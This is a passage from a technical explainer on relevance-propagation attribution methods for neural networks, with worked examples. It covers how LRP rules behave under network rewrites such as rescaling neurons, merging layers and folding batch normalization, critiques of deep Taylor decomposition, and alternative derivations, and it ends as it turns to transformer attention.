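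Rules that already give the bias a share, including LRP-0, the ε-rule and the z⁺-rule with $\max(0, b_j)$, give the same explanation, except that the bias's share now goes to the constant input $x_0$. Rules that leave the bias out give a different explanation. With a bias of +0.5 on neuron A, LRP-0 without the bias gave the two inputs $(5, -0.5)$, and after the rewriting it gives them $(4, 0)$ and $x_0$ the remaining 0.5. The zᴮ-rule is an exception. The lowest and highest values of $x_0$ are both 1, so its distance from either limit is zero and it gets nothing, which gives the same result as leaving the bias out.

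Real data often contain constant inputs that no one added. In the experiment on pairs of digits, black pixels had the value −0.5. A border pixel that is black in every image therefore contributes the same amount to a neuron each time, as a bias would. Whether that amount counts as a bias or as evidence from a pixel depends on the value chosen for black.

### Rescaling a neuron

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number $c$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, leaves the network's output unchanged. The neuron's output becomes $c$ times as large, but each of its contributions to the next layer stays the same. The bias keeps its sign. Training can end at any of these versions of the network, and all of them fit the data equally well.

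LRP-0, the αβ-rule, the γ-rule and the z⁺-rule distribute relevance according to ratios of contributions. Rescaling a neuron multiplies all contributions to it by the same factor and leaves its contributions to the next layer unchanged, so the ratios, and therefore the relevances, are the same for every $c$.

Under the ε-rule, the share of relevance a neuron passes on depends on the size of its pre-activation relative to a fixed number, ε, so the result depends on $c$. With ε = 1 in the lower layer, the two-neuron network gave $(2.5, 0.25)$. If neuron A's incoming weights are ten times as large and its outgoing weight is a tenth as large, A passes on ten elevenths of its relevance instead of half, and the result is $(3.32, -0.16)$. Setting ε relative to the typical pre-activation in the layer helps if the whole layer is rescaled by one factor, but not if only A is rescaled.

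Rescaling a hidden neuron does not change how the w²-rule divides relevance in the lowest layer, because it multiplies all the neuron's incoming weights by the same number. But it does change how the rule divides relevance among hidden neurons. If the output neuron used the w²-rule, its two weights of 1 would give A and B a relevance of 2 each. After doubling A's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight, the squares are 0.25 and 1, and A and B get 0.8 and 3.2. With a large enough $c$, A gets almost no relevance. Even in the lowest layer, the w²-rule depends on the units of the inputs. Expressing a length in centimeters instead of meters makes its weight 100 times smaller and its squared weight 10,000 times smaller. This matters a great deal for a table of ages, incomes and blood pressures, but little for pixels, which share a unit.

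Rescaling preserves the function only if multiplying the activation function's input by a positive factor $c$ also multiplies its output by $c$. This holds for ReLU and leaky ReLU, but not for tanh or GELU.

### Merging two linear layers

Two weighted sums in a row, with no activation function between them, are equal to a single weighted sum. If A and B in the running example had no ReLU, the network would compute

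$$(x_1 - x_2) + (x_1 + x_2) = 2x_1$$

for every input, and one could replace its two layers with a single neuron that has weights 2 and 0.

LRP-0 gives $(4, 0)$ at $(2, 1)$ for both the one-layer and two-layer versions. In the two-layer version, it multiplies by an intermediate value and then divides by the same value, so the intermediate values cancel. The z⁺-rule gives $(3, 1)$ for two layers and $(4, 0)$ for one, because it selects positive contributions before the effects of $x_2$ cancel in the two-layer version and after they cancel in the one-layer version. The w²-rule gives $(2, 2)$ for two layers and $(4, 0)$ for one.

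In the linear version, $x_2$ never affects the output, yet the z⁺-rule assigns it a quarter of the relevance. This violates Sensitivity(b), a requirement in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that an input should always get zero if the function doesn't depend on it.

Merging can also flip the sign of a bias. If the lower neuron has a bias of −1 and the upper neuron multiplies the lower neuron's output by −1, that bias adds +1 to the merged bias.

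### Folding batch normalization into the layer before it

Batch normalization is the most common reason for two linear steps in a row. In a trained network, it applies a fixed linear formula to a neuron's pre-activation $z$, with a mean $\mu$, a spread $\sigma$, a learned scale $a$ and a learned offset $t$:

$$y = a\,\frac{z - \mu}{\sigma} + t.$$

Engineers can therefore fold it into the weighted sum that comes before it. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the new weights and bias are

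$$w_{ij}' = \frac{a}{\sigma}\,w_{ij}, \qquad b_j' = \frac{a}{\sigma}\,(b_j - \mu) + t.$$

A network can satisfy $b_j \leq 0$ as written and violate it after batch normalization is folded into the layer. For example, a bias of −1 becomes +1 if the mean is −3, the spread is 2, the scale is 1 and there is no offset. The sign of the original bias has no effect on the folded bias $b_j'$, because the mean $\mu$ is the average pre-activation, which includes the original bias. Raising $b_j$ by 1 also raises $\mu$ by 1 and leaves $b_j'$ unchanged. Training a network to have non-positive biases therefore requires constraining $b_j'$.

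Early work often bypassed batch normalization, passing relevance through it unchanged. Guillemot, Heusele and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking Batch Normalization for better explainability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared bypassing with folding. If the scale is positive and the original neuron has no bias, bypassing gives the inputs the same shares of relevance as folding and then leaving out the new bias. If the scale is negative, folding reverses the sign of every weight, so the z⁺-rule with bypassing credits exactly the inputs that lowered the neuron's output.

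On MNIST and CIFAR-10, Guillemot and colleagues found that folding gave clearer heatmaps for convolutional networks. In fully connected networks with batch normalization, both treatments highlighted the whole center of the image, although fully connected networks without it had given good heatmaps. They judged the heatmaps by eye, from how strongly the object stood out against the background, so the comparison is only suggestive.

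Folding is harder when the layers come in a different order. If batch normalization follows the ReLU, it has to go into the next layer. Convolutional layers usually pad the image border with zeros, and since the padding comes after the normalization, the folded bias would have to be different near the border. In DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, a ReLU separates the normalization from the convolution that follows. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, found a way around this. For a positive scale, they replace the ReLU with a function that outputs the larger of $z$ and a threshold,

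$$\max(z, \theta), \qquad \theta = \mu - \frac{t\,\sigma}{a},$$

and apply the normalization afterward, where it can merge with the convolution. The outputs are identical. But a neuron that is off now outputs θ instead of zero. Its contribution to the next layer and the new bias there cancel in the forward pass, and yet LRP-0 assigns relevance to both. This is the same side effect that softplus has.

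### Does a standard form give better explanations?

Pahde and colleagues call this kind of rewriting canonization. It replaces a network with one that computes the same function but lacks the components that cause problems. They tested it on four pretrained classifiers with ImageNet photographs from 50 classes, using two measures for which higher is better. The first is the average drop in the class score as they blurred regions of the image, most relevant first. The second is the share of relevance inside a box around the object. Each cell gives the value before and after canonization, for the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1 and for a mixture of the ε- and z⁺-rules.

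| Network | Score drop, αβ-rule | Score drop, mixture | Share in box, αβ-rule | Share in box, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.71 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.69 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.69 → 0.79 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.71 → 0.77 |

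Canonization improved the score drop most for DenseNet, whose heatmaps had often concentrated on small groups of pixels that mattered little to the network. On ResNet-18, it moved relevance toward the object but did not change the score drop, so it is doubtful that the new heatmaps describe that network better. For EfficientNet, canonization made the αβ-rule worse on both measures, and Pahde and colleagues conclude that the rule itself suits this network poorly.

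They also tried 1,296 combinations of γ for different parts of a VGG-13 network, each with and without canonization. The best γ for the lowest layers, judged by the score drop, depended strongly on canonization. Published settings for a network with folded batch normalization may therefore be a bad choice for a network with unfolded batch normalization.

Canonization treats batch normalization uniformly, but it doesn't give every function a single standard form. Two networks without batch normalization can still compute the same function and get different relevances.

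### Where to put the brackets in a product

Some networks multiply activations with each other, for instance when one value gates another. A natural rule for a product of two factors gives each factor half of the relevance. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Hyperbolic Neural Networks via Geometry-Aware Relevance Propagation*, show that with more factors the shares depend on how the product is bracketed. If the network computes $abc$ as $(ab)c$, the factor $c$ gets half and $ab$ gets the other half, so the shares of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are $(1/4, 1/4, 1/2)$. If it computes $a(bc)$, they are $(1/2, 1/4, 1/4)$. In both cases the shares add up to the total relevance.

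Is there a rule that treats the factors alike and ignores the brackets? For factors above 1, Xiong and colleagues prove that there is only one, if the shares must add up to one, depend only on the two values being multiplied and vary continuously with them:

$$R_a = \frac{\log a}{\log a + \log b}\,R_{ab}.$$

The proof starts with a product of $n$ equal factors $q$. Each factor gets a share of $1/n$, by symmetry and because bracketing must not change the shares. If five such factors are grouped as $q^2 \cdot q^3$, the two groups must therefore get 2/5 and 3/5, in proportion to their logarithms. Continuity extends this to all other values. For example, the factors of $2 \cdot 4 \cdot 8$ get 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. The rule is of little use in most networks because activations can be zero or negative, and such values have no logarithm.

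The alternative is to treat the factors differently. Xiong and colleagues study hyperbolic networks, which represent data in a curved space. Two common coordinate systems describe this space, and a step that multiplies the data by a scale factor once in the first system does so twice in the second. For one point, splitting the relevance equally between data and scale factor gives $(3/4, 1/4)$ in the first system and $(5/8, 3/8)$ in the second. If all the relevance goes to the data, the number of multiplications no longer matters. The identity rule for GELU and SiLU does the same by assigning no relevance to the gate.

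In their tests, giving everything to the data beat equal splitting on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when they deleted the most relevant pixels. On CIFAR-10, however, deleting random pixels lowered the predicted probability even more. When they kept only the most relevant CIFAR-10 pixels, the new rule preserved the prediction better than any other method tested. Independence from the brackets is a good reason to prefer a rule, but these results don't show that it makes explanations more accurate in general.

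### Should equal functions get equal explanations?

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes this a requirement. Implementation invariance means that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs always get identical attributions. The argument is that an attribution assigns credit for the output to the inputs, and that this definition doesn't mention the inside of the network. Training may also reach either of two equivalent sets of weights by chance, and an explanation should not depend on which. The paper's counterexample to LRP is a pair of networks:

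$$f = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big), \qquad g = \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big).$$

They differ inside only when $x_1$ is below 1, and then both output zero. At $(3, 1)$, both output 1.

| Method | Relevances for $f$ | Relevances for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, baseline $(0, 0)$ | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| LRP-0, bias left out | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
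| LRP-0, bias as extra neuron | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The counterexample works because the cited version of LRP, from *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers*, leaves the bias out of the denominator, and $f$ and $g$ have their bias of −1 in different layers. If the denominator includes the bias and the bias keeps its share of the relevance, LRP-0 in a ReLU network equals gradient×input, which is the same for equal functions. The z⁺-rule also gives $f$ and $g$ the same explanation, but its explanation changes when one merges linear layers.

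*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also gives a general reason for the failure. LRP and DeepLIFT replace derivatives with ratios of differences, and the paper claims that the chain rule doesn't hold for these ratios. That claim is wrong for a chain with one neuron per layer, because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises only when neurons combine several inputs or a bias.

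The table below covers ReLU networks, where LRP-0 assigns a share of the relevance to the bias and the z⁺-rule includes $\max(0, b_j)$ in its denominator. For batch normalization, the table compares folding the normalization into the adjacent linear layer with treating it as a separate linear layer under the same rule.

| Rewriting | LRP-0 | ε-rule | z⁺-rule | w²-rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the inputs | changes | changes | changes | same |
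| Bias as constant input | same | same | same | changes |
| Rescaling a hidden neuron | same | changes | same | same only in the lowest layer |
| Merging linear layers | same | changes | changes | changes |
| Folding batch normalization | same | changes | changes | same |

Implementation invariance does not cover shifted inputs, because the two networks receive different numbers and so are not the same function. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* therefore proposes input invariance as an additional axiom. Gradient×input satisfies implementation invariance but not input invariance.

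LRP-0's good results depend on ReLU. A tanh neuron can be rewritten with a sigmoid, since $\tanh(z) = 2\sigma(2z) - 1$. For the tanh neuron with contributions of 4 and −1, LRP-0 gave the inputs 1.33 and −0.33. In the sigmoid version, it assigns 2.66 and −0.67 to the inputs and −1 to the bias.

Pahde and colleagues agree that invariance is desirable if one regards a network purely as a function. But they reply that propagation methods explain a prediction as messages passing between neurons, so the explanation depends on the network's structure by design. Montavon and colleagues drew the same distinction in 2015 and hoped that deep Taylor decomposition would reconcile the two views.

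Whether the reply succeeds depends on what the reader wants to know. Suppose $x_2$ is a loan applicant's income in the linear network that computes $2x_1$ in two layers. The applicant should be told that income made no difference. An engineer who plans to delete neuron A would want to know that $x_2$ supports neuron B, because the output does depend on $x_2$ once A is gone, so $(3, 1)$ is arguably the more useful answer. But the reply can't justify an explanation that changes when a neuron's incoming weights are multiplied by ten and its outgoing weight is divided by ten, or when the brackets in a product are moved, because these rewrites change nothing that the applicant or the engineer would care about.

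Invariance is also a weak requirement by itself, since even the uniform heatmap satisfies it. It restricts the choice of method only in combination with other axioms. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* cites a theorem that only methods that add up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input satisfy implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b), conservation relative to that baseline, and linearity. (Linearity means that the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their attributions.) Sarpong and Commey conclude that choosing an attribution method means choosing which axioms to keep. Someone who uses the z⁺-rule for its smooth heatmaps gives up implementation invariance, and should at least report how the network was written when they computed the relevances.

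## Does the Taylor argument justify the rules?

For a network with one hidden layer, each rule of deep Taylor decomposition is an exact Taylor expansion of a known function. In a deeper network, the function to expand is a relevance that is itself the result of an expansion. Sixt and Landgraf worked out what this recursion implies for ReLU networks if each root point $\tilde{x}$ may depend on the activations $x$ of its layer. Each expansion then requires the derivatives of the relevances in the layer above, which depend on how the root points change with $x$. LRP software skips these derivatives, so Sixt and Landgraf's propositions apply to the argument for the rules and don't directly describe the heatmaps.

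### Root points have to stay close

The counter-example with biases of −1 illustrated that a root point must lie in the same linear region as the input. Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition states that the admissible region for a layer's relevances is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer to the output.

The proof starts at the output, where the relevance is the logit and the two regions are the same. The relevances one layer down contain the slopes of the relevances above, so they change wherever the upper part of the network changes slope. A further layer can therefore add boundaries but never remove one.

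A deep network can have very many small linear regions, so a root used to expand the whole network must lie close to the input. Expanding layer by layer was meant to avoid this restriction, but according to the proposition it doesn't.

However, the proposition covers all relevances of a layer taken together, while the method uses a separate root for each neuron. Suppose neuron A in the two-neuron example has a bias of −0.5. At $(2, 1)$, the z⁺-rule's root for B is the origin. A is off there, so the origin is outside the linear region of the input. B's expansion is still exact, because B's output doesn't depend on A. In a deeper network, B's relevance can depend on A through the layers above, so it may matter that A is off at the root.

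### Fixed roots lead back to gradient×input

In the second proposition, the root points don't move when the input changes slightly. The relevances then have the form

$$R_i(x) = R_i(\tilde{x}) + (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The proof applies the product rule to the recursion, where each term is a slope times a distance from the root. The slope is constant within a linear region, and with a fixed root the distance grows as fast as the activation. The derivative of each relevance is therefore the slope from the layer above. Multiplying these slopes from layer to layer gives the gradient of the network, by the chain rule. If $\tilde{x}$ and $R_i(\tilde{x})$ are both zero, the result is gradient×input.

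The first term can't always be ignored. If A's root is fixed at $(1, 1)$ and B's at the origin, with both biases zero again, the relevances at $(2, 1)$ are $(3, 1)$, as under the z⁺-rule, while gradient×input gives $(4, 0)$. At $(3, 2)$ the relevances are $(5, 1)$, and gradient×input gives $(6, 0)$. The difference is $(-1, 1)$ both times, so fixed roots give gradient×input plus an offset that is constant throughout the linear region.

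The z⁺-rule itself gives $(4, 2)$ at $(3, 2)$, because its root for A has moved to $(2, 2)$.

Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots legitimate and even attractive, since one would have to search for a root only once per linear region. The theory allows the root to jump at the boundary between two regions. But deep Taylor decomposition was meant to be more stable than the gradient, and with fixed roots it changes with the input exactly as gradient×input does.

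### Moving roots leave the answer open

If the root moves with the input, the product rule produces another term. With one variable and a slope of $s$,

$$R(x) = s\,\big(x - \tilde{x}(x)\big), \qquad R'(x) = s\,\big(1 - \tilde{x}'(x)\big).$$

The relevances in the layer below depend on $R'(x)$, and therefore on how fast the root point moves. With several neurons, the root point for one neuron's relevance can also depend on another neuron's activation. This is the third proposition, from which Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one can justify any explanation by choosing suitable root points.

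The two-neuron network shows how. In the first step of the backward pass, A's relevance is its activation minus a reference value, which is 0. At $(2, 1)$ this gives a relevance of 1. Now let the reference value be $B - 3$. It is still 0 at this input, because $B = 3$, and A's relevance is still 1. But as a function of the inputs, that relevance is now

$$A - (B - 3) = (x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) + 3 = 3 - 2x_2.$$

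It depends only on $x_2$, so $x_2$ gets the full relevance of 1. With a reference value of $3 - B$, A's relevance becomes $2x_1 - 3$, and $x_1$ gets all of it. Both versions conserve A's relevance and assign no negative relevance, so conservation and non-negativity don't distinguish between them.

Nobody would choose these reference values. They also become negative for slightly different inputs, and activations can't be negative. A stricter theory could exclude them by requiring every reference point to be both a possible activation and a root. Montavon and colleagues recommend choosing roots within the permitted range, but the general recursion doesn't require it. Sixt and Landgraf call a theory that can justify anything "clearly insufficient."

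How much freedom would remain under the stricter demands? B's only root among non-negative inputs is the origin, so its messages have to be 2 and 1. A's roots are the points $(c, c)$ with $c \geq 0$, and its messages are $2 - c$ and $c - 1$. The inputs then get

$$R_1 = 4 - c, \qquad R_2 = c.$$

If A's messages must also be nonnegative, $c$ has to be between 1 and 2, so $x_2$ can get anything from a quarter to half of the output. The z⁺-rule gives it the minimum, but nothing in the theory makes the minimum the right answer. Sixt and Landgraf contrast this with Shapley values, which are the only way of dividing a joint payoff in game theory that satisfies a set of four axioms. Deep Taylor decomposition has no comparable uniqueness result.

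(The fourth proposition is the earlier result about higher derivatives in networks with smooth activation functions.)

### Where the rules put their roots

The rules don't constrain a root to the required region, so Sixt and Landgraf checked where the roots lie. They used a network of three ReLU layers, each ten neurons wide, with ten inputs, random weights and non-positive biases. They didn't train it, since one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they computed the root points of LRP-0, the γ-rule, the w²-rule and the z⁺-rule, and compared the network's gradient at each root with its gradient at the input.

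All four rules placed some roots where the gradient differed from the gradient at the input. For the γ-rule with γ = 1, only 38.70% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. At 13.85% of the roots, the network's output was the same as at the input. These roots can't explain the output, because moving from the input to them doesn't change it.

The 38.70% figure may overestimate the share of roots that were admissible, because two points can have the same gradient and still belong to different linear regions, and the test didn't check for a path between them. It may also be an underestimate, because a root can fail the test even though its own neuron's expansion is exact, as with B's root above.

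The paper is also inconsistent about how to locate the points. Its formula moves the input until the neuron's pre-activation is zero, but its pseudocode moves it until the pre-activation has fallen by the neuron's relevance. These are the same only if relevance equals activation, as it does in a one-layer network. The resulting relevances matched those of the Captum package to within $10^{-8}$, but this doesn't distinguish the two versions, because both assign the same relevances.

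The experiment confirms that the rules don't respect linear regions, but the exact percentage deserves little weight. Sixt and Landgraf expect the mismatch to be worse in larger networks, which have many more regions.

### Is relevance an activation times a constant?

Extending the Taylor argument from one layer to many requires assuming that a neuron's relevance is $R_j = x_j c_j$, where $c_j$ is a positive constant. This is probably the weakest step in the derivation. Sixt and Landgraf point out that no such constant can exist for all inputs, because a different input can produce a completely different output and therefore a different amount of relevance.

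For the z⁺-rule, even their concession that the factor could be locally constant is too generous. In the two-neuron network, the factor for $x_1$ was $2 - x_2 / x_1$, which varies within a single linear region. To see the effect, add a layer below, with non-negative inputs $u_1$ and $u_2$:

$$x_1 = u_1 + u_2, \qquad x_2 = u_2.$$

At $u = (1, 1)$ we again have $x = (2, 1)$, and the z⁺-rule gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ relevances of 3 and 1. It then splits the 3 equally between $u_1$ and $u_2$ and passes the 1 to $u_2$. The result is $(1.5, 2.5)$.

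Now do the same step without the assumption. The relevance of $x_1$ is

$$x_1 c_1 = 2x_1 - x_2 = 2u_1 + u_2.$$

The only root of $x_1 c_1$ among non-negative inputs is the origin, so the Taylor expansion gives $u_1$ a relevance of 2 and $u_2$ a relevance of 1. Adding the 1 that $u_2$ gets from $x_2$ makes the result $(2, 2)$. The two answers differ because the slope of $x_1 c_1$ is the sum of $c_1$ times the slope of $x_1$, which is $(1.5, 1.5)$, and $x_1$ times the slope of $c_1$, which is $(0.5, -0.5)$. The assumption that $c_1$ is constant drops the second term.

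Gradient×input also gives $(2, 2)$, since the output is $2(u_1 + u_2)$. The relevances of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to the output, so their gradients add up to the output's gradient. If both relevances are linear and both expansions use the origin as the root, the expansions must add up to gradient×input.

The assumption is exactly true for LRP-0 within a linear region, because $c_j$ is then the derivative of the output with respect to $x_j$. It is only approximate for the z⁺-rule, even though deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to improve on LRP-0.

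The one-layer results do not assume that $c_j$ is constant. Neither do conservation and positivity, which require only that the shares are non-negative and add up to one. A non-positive bias also still guarantees a root on the z⁺-rule's segment, because $x_j c_j$ is zero where the neuron is off, for any finite $c_j$. But if $c_j$ varies, the messages are no longer the terms of a Taylor expansion of the relevance, which was the reason for preferring the z⁺-rule's shares in a deep network to other shares that also add up to one. If the factors vary little in wide layers, as LRP's developers argue, the z⁺-rule may still be close to the expansion. How close depends on the network and on how far away the roots are.

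### Learning the roots from data

The choice of root doesn't have to rest on the weights and the permitted range alone. PatternAttribution, which Sixt and Landgraf describe as a way to learn root points from data, has this search direction in its simplest form:

$$v_i = \operatorname{cov}(x_i, z_j).$$

Suppose that $x_1$ is a signal plus some disturbance and $x_2$ is the disturbance alone. Neuron A subtracts $x_2$ from $x_1$ and recovers the signal. If signal and disturbance are independent, $x_2$ has no covariance with A's pre-activation, so the direction is $(1, 0)$ and $x_1$ gets all of A's relevance. At $(2, 1)$ the root is $(1, 1)$, the input with the signal removed. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are instead independent and have equal variance, the direction is $(1, -1)$. The root is then $(1.5, 1.5)$, and each input gets half of the relevance, as under the w²-rule.

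The data thus determine which root to use from the range the theory left open, on the grounds that the root should remove what the neuron detects and keep the disturbance. I think this is the best answer so far to the problem of choosing a root for a single neuron. But it doesn't repair the recursion, because the root still moves with the input even though the learned direction is fixed, so the third proposition applies. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) also found that PatternAttribution's explanations don't depend on the parameters of later layers.

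*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) accepts that roots can lie outside the region where the network is linear and treats this as a reason to look for better ones. It trains a procedure for finding them by gradient descent and selects the final root by constrained optimization. The paper reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers. Better scores are a good reason to use the learned roots, but the training objective, not Taylor's theorem, then guides the choice of roots.

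### What speaks for the Taylor view

In their review of interpretation methods, Montavon and colleagues present the derivation as a statement about the relevance model. The derivation is correct given that model, and the criticism concerns how well the model fits.

They also have an argument that doesn't need the model. Two nearly identical inputs should get nearly identical explanations, and gradient×input violates this at every boundary between linear regions. Their example is the larger of two non-negative numbers. One can write it as a ReLU network:

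$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 - x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_2 - x_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\max(0, x_1 + x_2).$$

| Input | Output | Gradient×input | z⁺-rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1.01, 1)$ | 1.01 | (1.01, 0) | (0.51, 0.5) |
| $(1, 1.01)$ | 1.01 | (0, 1.01) | (0.5, 0.51) |

Gradient×input moves its attribution of the whole output from one input to the other, while the z⁺-rule's attribution hardly changes. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) reports a similar difference on VGG-16. Random noise with a standard deviation of $10^{-5}$ changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5% and the other rules' maps by 0.06% to 0.11%.

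Continuity is a good reason to use the z⁺-rule, even if $(2, 2)$ is the more faithful Taylor expansion in the example with $u_1$ and $u_2$. But the rule is continuous regardless of how it is derived, and the uniform heatmap is continuous too.

The 2019 overview by Montavon, Binder and colleagues bases the choice of rule on the properties of the layers and on asking the user what kind of explanation is easiest to understand. Sixt and Landgraf take this as an admission that the theory doesn't determine which rule to use. The advice seems reasonable to me in practice, but it is hard to reconcile with statements such as one Sixt and Landgraf quote from a 2022 overview by Holzinger and colleagues, that LRP's theoretical underpinning makes it "a trustworthy and robust explanation method".

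The critique didn't end the use of the framework. *AttnLRP* (2024) derives new rules for the attention layers of language models within it.

### Relevance as a flow that follows a reference

Gibaru and Nyiri replace the Taylor expansion with an optimization problem. They treat relevance as a flow through the network, from the output back to the inputs. The flow into each hidden neuron must equal the flow out of it, and the amount that starts at the output is the score. Many flows satisfy these constraints. To choose one, the user specifies a reference, which assigns each connection a number $\rho_{ij}$ computed from the forward pass.

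The method then measures how far each neuron's split is from the reference. Let $n_j$ be the sum of the absolute messages from neuron $j$, let $p_{ij}$ be the fraction of $n_j$ that goes to input $i$, and let $q_{ij}$ be the corresponding fraction for the absolute reference values. The quantity to minimize is a relative entropy:

$$\sum_j n_j \sum_i p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}.$$

The messages from a neuron must also have the same signs as the reference values, or all have the opposite signs. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that exactly one conserving flow minimizes this quantity, provided the reference values at each neuron don't add up to zero. Its messages are

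$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} \rho_{i'j}}\,R_j.$$

Using the contributions $x_i w_{ij}$ as the reference gives LRP-0, using only the positive contributions gives the z⁺-rule, and another choice gives the αβ-rule.

For neuron A, whose contributions are 2 and −1, the reference determines which rule has the lower relative entropy. If the reference is the absolute values of the contributions, LRP-0's split of 2 and −1 has a relative entropy of zero, and the z⁺-rule's split of 1 and 0 has a relative entropy of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If the reference is only the positive contributions, the z⁺-rule has a relative entropy of zero and LRP-0 has an infinite one.

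The minimum is always zero, so the minimizing flow has exactly the same proportions as the reference. The theorem is therefore close to a restatement of the rule, and Gibaru and Nyiri say that it doesn't select a reference or guarantee a faithful explanation. The usual αβ-rule formula breaks conservation at a neuron with only positive contributions, but the minimization settles this case by selecting the z⁺-rule's shares.

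The entropy matters more in a variant that compares the whole flow with the forward contributions, connection by connection. The forward contributions don't generally form a conserving flow, so the solution can't generally match them exactly. The solution is a new rule called Sinkhorn relevance propagation, and an iterative algorithm computes it.

This framework treats biases as constant inputs, so the total it conserves includes their share of the relevance, and it needs no condition on their sign. For the z⁺-rule, treating biases this way is the same as adding $\max(0, b_j)$ to the denominator.

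### Relevance as a game played backward

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) derives gradients and the αβ-rule from two games. In each game, a token starts at the output and moves down through the network, and two players take turns deciding what happens to it. The paper builds on a proof by Gaubert and Vlassopoulos that the output of a ReLU network is the value of such a game.

In the first game, the player whose turn it is either stops or continues. If the player continues, the token moves to a random input of the neuron, with probabilities proportional to the absolute weights, and its value is multiplied by their sum. If the chosen input's weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. The bias is an immediate payoff for continuing, so stopping is better when the neuron is off.

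In the two-neuron network at $(2, 1)$, both neurons are active and neither player stops. The token reaches $x_1$ through both A and B, with a weight of 1 and the first player to move in each case. It reaches $x_2$ through B with the first player to move and through A with the opponent to move. Subtracting the opponent's visits from the first player's gives the gradient, 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The paper proves that this subtraction gives the gradient for every ReLU network if both players play optimally.

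In the second game, the players also choose where the token goes. The game rewards them for keeping their choices random, to a degree that a temperature τ controls. When a player chooses among positive contributions in the lowest layer, the best strategy is to pick input $i$ with a probability proportional to

$$(x_i w_{ij}^+)^{1/\tau}.$$

At τ = 1, these probabilities are the z⁺-rule's shares. The token goes from the output to A with probability 1/4 and to B with probability 3/4. From A it always goes to $x_1$, and from B it goes to $x_1$ with probability 2/3. It therefore ends at $x_1$ with probability 3/4 and at $x_2$ with probability 1/4, and multiplying these by the output of 4 gives the familiar $(3, 1)$. Negative contributions form a second stream in which the opponent moves, and α and β weight the two streams. For τ = 1, *Playing the Network Backward* proves that the game gives the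 αβ-rule for ReLU networks. The deep Taylor decomposition of Montavon and colleagues had justified only the case α = 1 and β = 0.

In this game, the token can end at a bias. With a bias of +0.5 on neuron A, the token stops there one time in five, so the bias keeps 0.3, as it does with $\max(0, b_j)$ in the denominator. The token can also end at the small number ε from the ε-rule. As in the entropic account, a bias can have either sign, and its sign determines which stream it belongs to.

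The games explain more rules than the Taylor argument did, and they lead to new ones. With τ = 0.5, the players favor large contributions, and the result in the example is $(3.28, 0.72)$. A risk-averse player avoids neurons whose pre-activations are uncertain. But these preferences add parameters to a theory that was supposed to help choose between rules. τ = 1 is special because it reproduces LRP, and the game gives no independent reason to prefer it. The theory also provides no way to choose between the first game, which leads to gradient×input and $(4, 0)$, and the second, which leads to $(3, 1)$.

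## What changes in transformers and language models?

LRP-0 divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to each input times a fixed weight. In a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, some of the numbers that multiply a signal aren't fixed, because the network computes them from the same input. A relevance rule must then specify how to split the product's relevance between the signal and the multiplier.

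### Three multipliers that depend on the input

A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of activations. Attention heads combine information from different tokens. For token $j$, a head computes a query, and for every token $i$ that it reads, a key and a value $v_i$. The score $q_{ij}$ measures how well the query matches the key. Softmax turns the scores into attention weights $p_{ij}$, which add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

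$$y_j = \sum_i p_{ij} v_i, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_{ij}}}{\sum_{i'} e^{q_{i'j}}}.$$

Suppose a head reads two tokens with values 4 and 0 and attention scores 1.10 and 0. The weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. Gradient×input gives the first token a relevance of 3 for its value and another 0.82 for its effect on the weights. The query also affects the weights and gets 0.82, so the relevances add up to 4.65 instead of 3.

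In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) prove that this excess is twice the covariance between scores and values, with the attention weights as probabilities. They assume that both are centered, but the formula also holds in this example. The covariance is unlikely to be zero because the network computes scores and values from the same tokens.

Normalization layers keep the size of the activations steady. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, computes the mean $\mu$ and the spread $\sigma$ of the current activations, and then applies a learned scale $a_i$ and offset $t_i$:

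$$y_i = a_i\,\frac{x_i - \mu}{\sigma} + t_i.$$

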